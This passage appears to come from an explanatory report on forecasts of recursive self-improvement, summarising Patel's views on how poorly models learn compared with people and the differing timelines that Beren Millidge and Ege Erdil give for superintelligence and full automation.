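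Patel still thinks models learn badly compared with people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and cited how quickly people master a new video game as a key difference. But Patel no longer believes that models must learn as well as people before they can do the research that would fix the problem. Success in mathematics is good evidence that a system with poor sample efficiency can still make discoveries, but weaker evidence that it will discover how to learn efficiently, because a computer can check a proof at once, while a test of learning on the job might take months.

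Patel's forecast could still fail if models never overcome this weakness. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that superintelligence might not arrive by 2036 if models become extremely good at everything people turn into a test but never generalise well enough or learn to keep learning. Millidge considers this unlikely. Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI systems to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by 2027, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Such games would test part of Patel's claim if they were new to the systems and someone counted how many hours of play the systems needed.
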